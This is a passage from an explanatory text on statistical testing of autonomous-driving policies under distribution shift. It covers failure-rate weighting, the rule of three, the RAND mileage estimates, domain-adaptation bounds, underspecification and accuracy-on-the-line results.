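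### Failure rates and frequencies

A car's overall failure rate $F$ is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each condition occurs times how often the car fails in it:

$$F=\sum_c p_c f_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of runs in condition $c$ and $f_c$ is the number of failures per run there. In the nine-condition experiment, the four policies averaged 1.9 failures per run in the closest conditions, 4.7 in the in-between ones and 10.1 in the most distant. Suppose that these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of a car's driving (an invented mix). Then

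$$F=0.90\times1.9+0.08\times4.7+0.02\times10.1=1.71+0.38+0.20\approx2.3$$

Three quarters of the failures would happen in familiar conditions and fewer than a tenth in the most distant ones. A tester looking for faults should still drive in the most distant conditions, because each run there reveals five times as many failures as a run in familiar conditions. But halving the failure rate in familiar conditions would lower $F$ to 1.4, while preventing every failure in the most distant conditions would lower it only to 2.1.

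As a policy improves in familiar conditions, a larger share of its failures happens outside them. If the familiar rate fell to 0.1 failures per run and the other rates stayed the same, $F$ would be about 0.67, and 87% of the failures would happen outside familiar conditions. The same is probably true of a policy that has just passed a clean test in familiar conditions: most of its failures would happen elsewhere. The sum also counts a brush with the kerb and a fatal crash equally. If failures in the most distant conditions did ten times as much harm on average as other failures, they would account for about half of the harm in the original example.

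Which policy is better can also depend on the mix of conditions. With the invented mix, DAVE-2 would have about 1.1 failures per run and the vision transformer 3.2, although the transformer failed less often in the most distant conditions. If a car drove only in the closest and most distant conditions, the transformer would be better once the distant ones made up about 40% of the driving.

Testers don't have to drive in the right proportions as long as they record results separately for each condition. In his cat and dog example, Wiesbrock assumes that Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives a true accuracy of 90.7%. The testers who measured 94% and 86% could both have reached that figure by reweighting their results to match that ratio. For driving, the proportions are much harder to find, as the lack of mileage figures for Tesla's cars in fog shows.

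### The rule of three

Suppose that a policy completes 300 runs without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a policy that rarely fails can easily get through 300 runs. If each run fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

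The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. A single failure raises it to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6%, and the tester would need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

The runs have to be independent. Three hundred repeats of one route in a simulator that always behaves identically provide no more evidence than one run. The number of policies tested also matters. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so if a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is about 63%.

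Even with independent runs, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If all 300 runs were on sunny afternoons, they provide no bound for night driving. If they followed the invented mix, about six were in the most distant conditions, and six clean runs alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in those conditions. If the car then moves to a region where such conditions make up 20% of driving instead of 2%, up to about 8% of its runs could fail because of those conditions alone, even though the test gave a bound of 1%.

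### Hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that the rule of three requires enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent run gives

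$$n=\frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

This assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do have accidents, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
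| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distance in the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would need to drive just as far in total. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't prove safety before cars go on sale, and that developers also need simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects.

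Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He read the RAND graph as showing that a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The table gives 1.6 million miles, but it uses only reported crashes. Counting crashes instead of deaths works only if crashes involving driverless cars are no deadlier than those involving human drivers. A policy that rarely scrapes other cars but doesn't brake for pedestrians would violate that assumption. Bishop's figure also assumes the cars don't crash during the test, and Google's cars had already had 11 crashes, though seven were too minor to require a report to the authorities.

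If proof on the road can come only after the cars are in wide use, regulators have to decide how much uncertainty to accept beforehand. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that putting the cars on the road early may help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash could cause a public backlash that stops the industry. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), which announces a later RAND report, favours introducing the cars before they are nearly perfect. That argument is about the harm of delay and doesn't make the evidence from test drives any stronger.

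Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) repeated that measuring meaningful crash rates would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, if not billions. They added that compliance with existing rules can't substitute for that data, since a driverless car could meet every US federal safety standard and still drive into a wall.

Commercial fleets have grown since then, so the calculated number of years is out of date, but the mix of roads and weather is still a problem. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads and all weather. A company that drives 275 million miles in sunny cities has to compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities and weather. The benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994. After a major software update, the miles already recorded were driven by a different policy.

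### What theory guarantees when conditions change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a guarantee that survives a change of conditions. They considered a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether to brake. It trains in a source domain $S$, for instance daytime, and then works in a target domain $T$, for instance night. Without a correction for finite samples, their bound on its error at night is

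$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of daytime images that $h$ gets wrong. A test in familiar conditions estimates only this term.

Two classifiers may disagree more often at night than by day, or less often. The distance $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between those two rates among all pairs of classifiers that the chosen network design could represent. If two braking rules disagree on 2% of daytime images and 42% of night images, and no other pair shows a larger difference, half the distance is 40 percentage points. Estimating the distance requires images from both domains but no correct answers.

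The best joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of daytime and night-time errors that any single classifier of this design can achieve. It is large when the same image has different correct answers in the two domains, as can happen when a wet road in one looks like an icy road in the other. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the target domain, so testers usually have to assume it is small.

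The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. At night, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher at night than by day, by the definition of the distance. By day, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

With a source error of 1%, half a distance of 40% and a best joint error of 3%, the night-time error is at most 44%, but it could equally well be 1%. The distance depends on the worst pair of classifiers the design allows, and whatever makes that pair disagree may have no effect on the classifier under test. For large networks, the bound often doesn't rule out any error rate, because half the distance is 100% if the design is flexible enough for two classifiers to agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image.

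The theory also covers only separate yes-or-no answers, not the feedback loop of a policy that steers.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that ordinary training produces classifiers that agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. A test in familiar conditions can't distinguish between these networks, so the developer gets one of them by chance.

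They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the copies varied:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
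| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on familiar images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's small lead on familiar images did little to predict which would do best on the altered ones. A larger network that had first trained on a huge collection of other pictures was more accurate throughout, but its copies varied in the same way.

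Chance still explains far less of the loss than the change of images does. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while a typical copy was only 2 or 3 points from the average. Underspecification therefore explains the differences between similar networks but not the large loss they share.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward the wrong cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion they suspect is cancerous, and a classifier needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs. Every well-trained copy of the classifier should then have the same fault. The standard construction site in CARLA is closer to underspecification, because two rules for changing lanes fit the recordings equally well. Retraining a policy could produce the other rule without changing its score in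 familiar conditions, so a clean test result applies only to the network tested and not to the method used to train it.

### Scores that rise together

Scores on familiar data can still be very informative. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the models' scores on the two lay close to a single line, so models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. $R^2$, which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for new photographs of everyday objects, 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for small pictures with artificial fog. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

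The line appears when both accuracies are on a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues also constructed a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function that converts an accuracy to this scale, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

where the slope $s$ depends on the shift. With $s=0.7$, the value in one of their simulations, a familiar accuracy of 95% corresponds to 87.5% on shifted data, and 99% corresponds to 94.8%. The better model makes fewer errors in both places, but its error rate grows about fivefold under the shift, compared with two and a half times for the weaker one. A strong correlation is therefore compatible with a large gap, which the bound by Ben-David and colleagues permits but can't predict.

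Some shifts produced no such line. Among models that were 95% accurate at recognising tumours in familiar tissue images, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. When random noise was added to small pictures, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. Pretraining on other images sometimes put models on a different line. Before relying on a line, a tester needs to have results from several models on both kinds of data and to check that the new policy is similar enough to those models.

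These results don't contradict those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from poor to excellent, and over such a range, models that score better in familiar conditions usually score better in shifted ones too. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only a fraction of a point on familiar images, so small differences in what each had learned could easily outweigh a lead on those images. Choosing between the last few candidates for a car is more like comparing those copies. For instance, the NAVSIM ranking poorly predicted which of six policies would keep their distance from pedestrians.

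### A test with driving data

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of both ideas on recorded traffic. They used about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data and trained networks to predict a vehicle's path. In each experiment, they withheld about 15% of the scenes from training because they were unusual in one respect. One withheld set contained the scenes with the most road users that people had judged irrelevant to the car, and the researchers deleted those road users before testing. Another contained the scenes with the most safety-critical encounters, and a third contained scenes with unusual road layouts.

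The table gives the distance in metres between the predicted and actual end of the path, for the best of six predictions. The first number is for familiar scenes and the second is for the withheld ones. The naive predictor receives only the vehicle's past movement, with no map or data on other traffic.

| Predictor | Irrelevant road users | Safety-critical encounters | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
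| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.11 → 2.36 | 2.72 → 2.93 |
| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 | 2.76 → 3.35 | 2.53 → 3.46 |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.49 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 → 5.45 | 3.83 → 4.14 | 3.88 → 4.56 |
| Naive | 11.36 → 12.76 | 10.96 → 11.29 | 8.04 → 7.68 |

The ranking stayed the same in the first two experiments. In the third, AutoBot was slightly better than Wayformer on familiar roads but clearly worse on the withheld ones. This fits both ideas, because the large differences between predictors remained after the shift and AutoBot's small lead did not.

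Comparing AutoBot and Wayformer doesn't directly test underspecification, because they have different designs. Navarro and colleagues trained each network once per experiment and attribute all the differences to the shift, but chance in training could account for some of them. Training several copies of each network with different random seeds would show whether it does. A problem in AutoBot's set-up might also explain the reversal, because its average error over the whole path is about as large as its error at the end. For the other predictors, the average error is at most about 40% as large as the error at the end.

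The result also depends on the measure. In the safety-critical scenes, the distance error rose by an average of 11%, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose by 26%. By the second measure, Wayformer was worse than the naive predictor even in familiar scenes. These networks predict recorded movements and never steer, so the experiment can't show the drift that a closed-loop test would reveal.

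### Four possible results

A policy tested in both familiar and shifted conditions can pass or fail in each, which gives four possible results. It passes a test if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a limit chosen in advance, so a handful of clean runs isn't enough.

| | Passes in shifted conditions | Fails in shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in familiar conditions** | The policy can handle both sets of conditions | The policy can do the familiar task, but something about the change defeats it |
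| **Fails in familiar conditions** | The shifted test may be easier or may miss the failures | The policy has a basic problem, and the shifted result says little about generalisation |

Passing the tests in both familiar and shifted conditions is the strongest result, but it covers only the shifts tested. It is most useful if the testers chose the shifted conditions themselves and the developer had not seen them.

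If a policy passes the familiar test but fails the unfamiliar one, the tester can reject the claim that the policy works everywhere but doesn't yet know why it failed. Running an expert program on the same routes, as in Fail2Drive, and retraining the policy on the new conditions can help find the cause. The failure may be acceptable outside the declared domain, but inside it the manufacturer has to improve the policy or narrow the domain.

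If a policy fails only the familiar test, the tester should be suspicious of the comparison. The shifted test may have been easier, as in Navarro and colleagues' experiment, where the withheld road layouts were mostly long, straight roads and the naive predictor did better on them than on the familiar ones. The result could also come from chance, too few runs of the shifted test, or a score that rewards a car for hardly moving. In any case, the policy isn't ready for the road, because most of its driving will probably be in the conditions where it fails.

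When a policy fails both tests, as TCP does on Fail2Drive, a small difference between its failure rates doesn't show that it is robust. The developer should get the policy to work in familiar conditions and then repeat both tests, since the new version's performance may drop much more in unfamiliar conditions.
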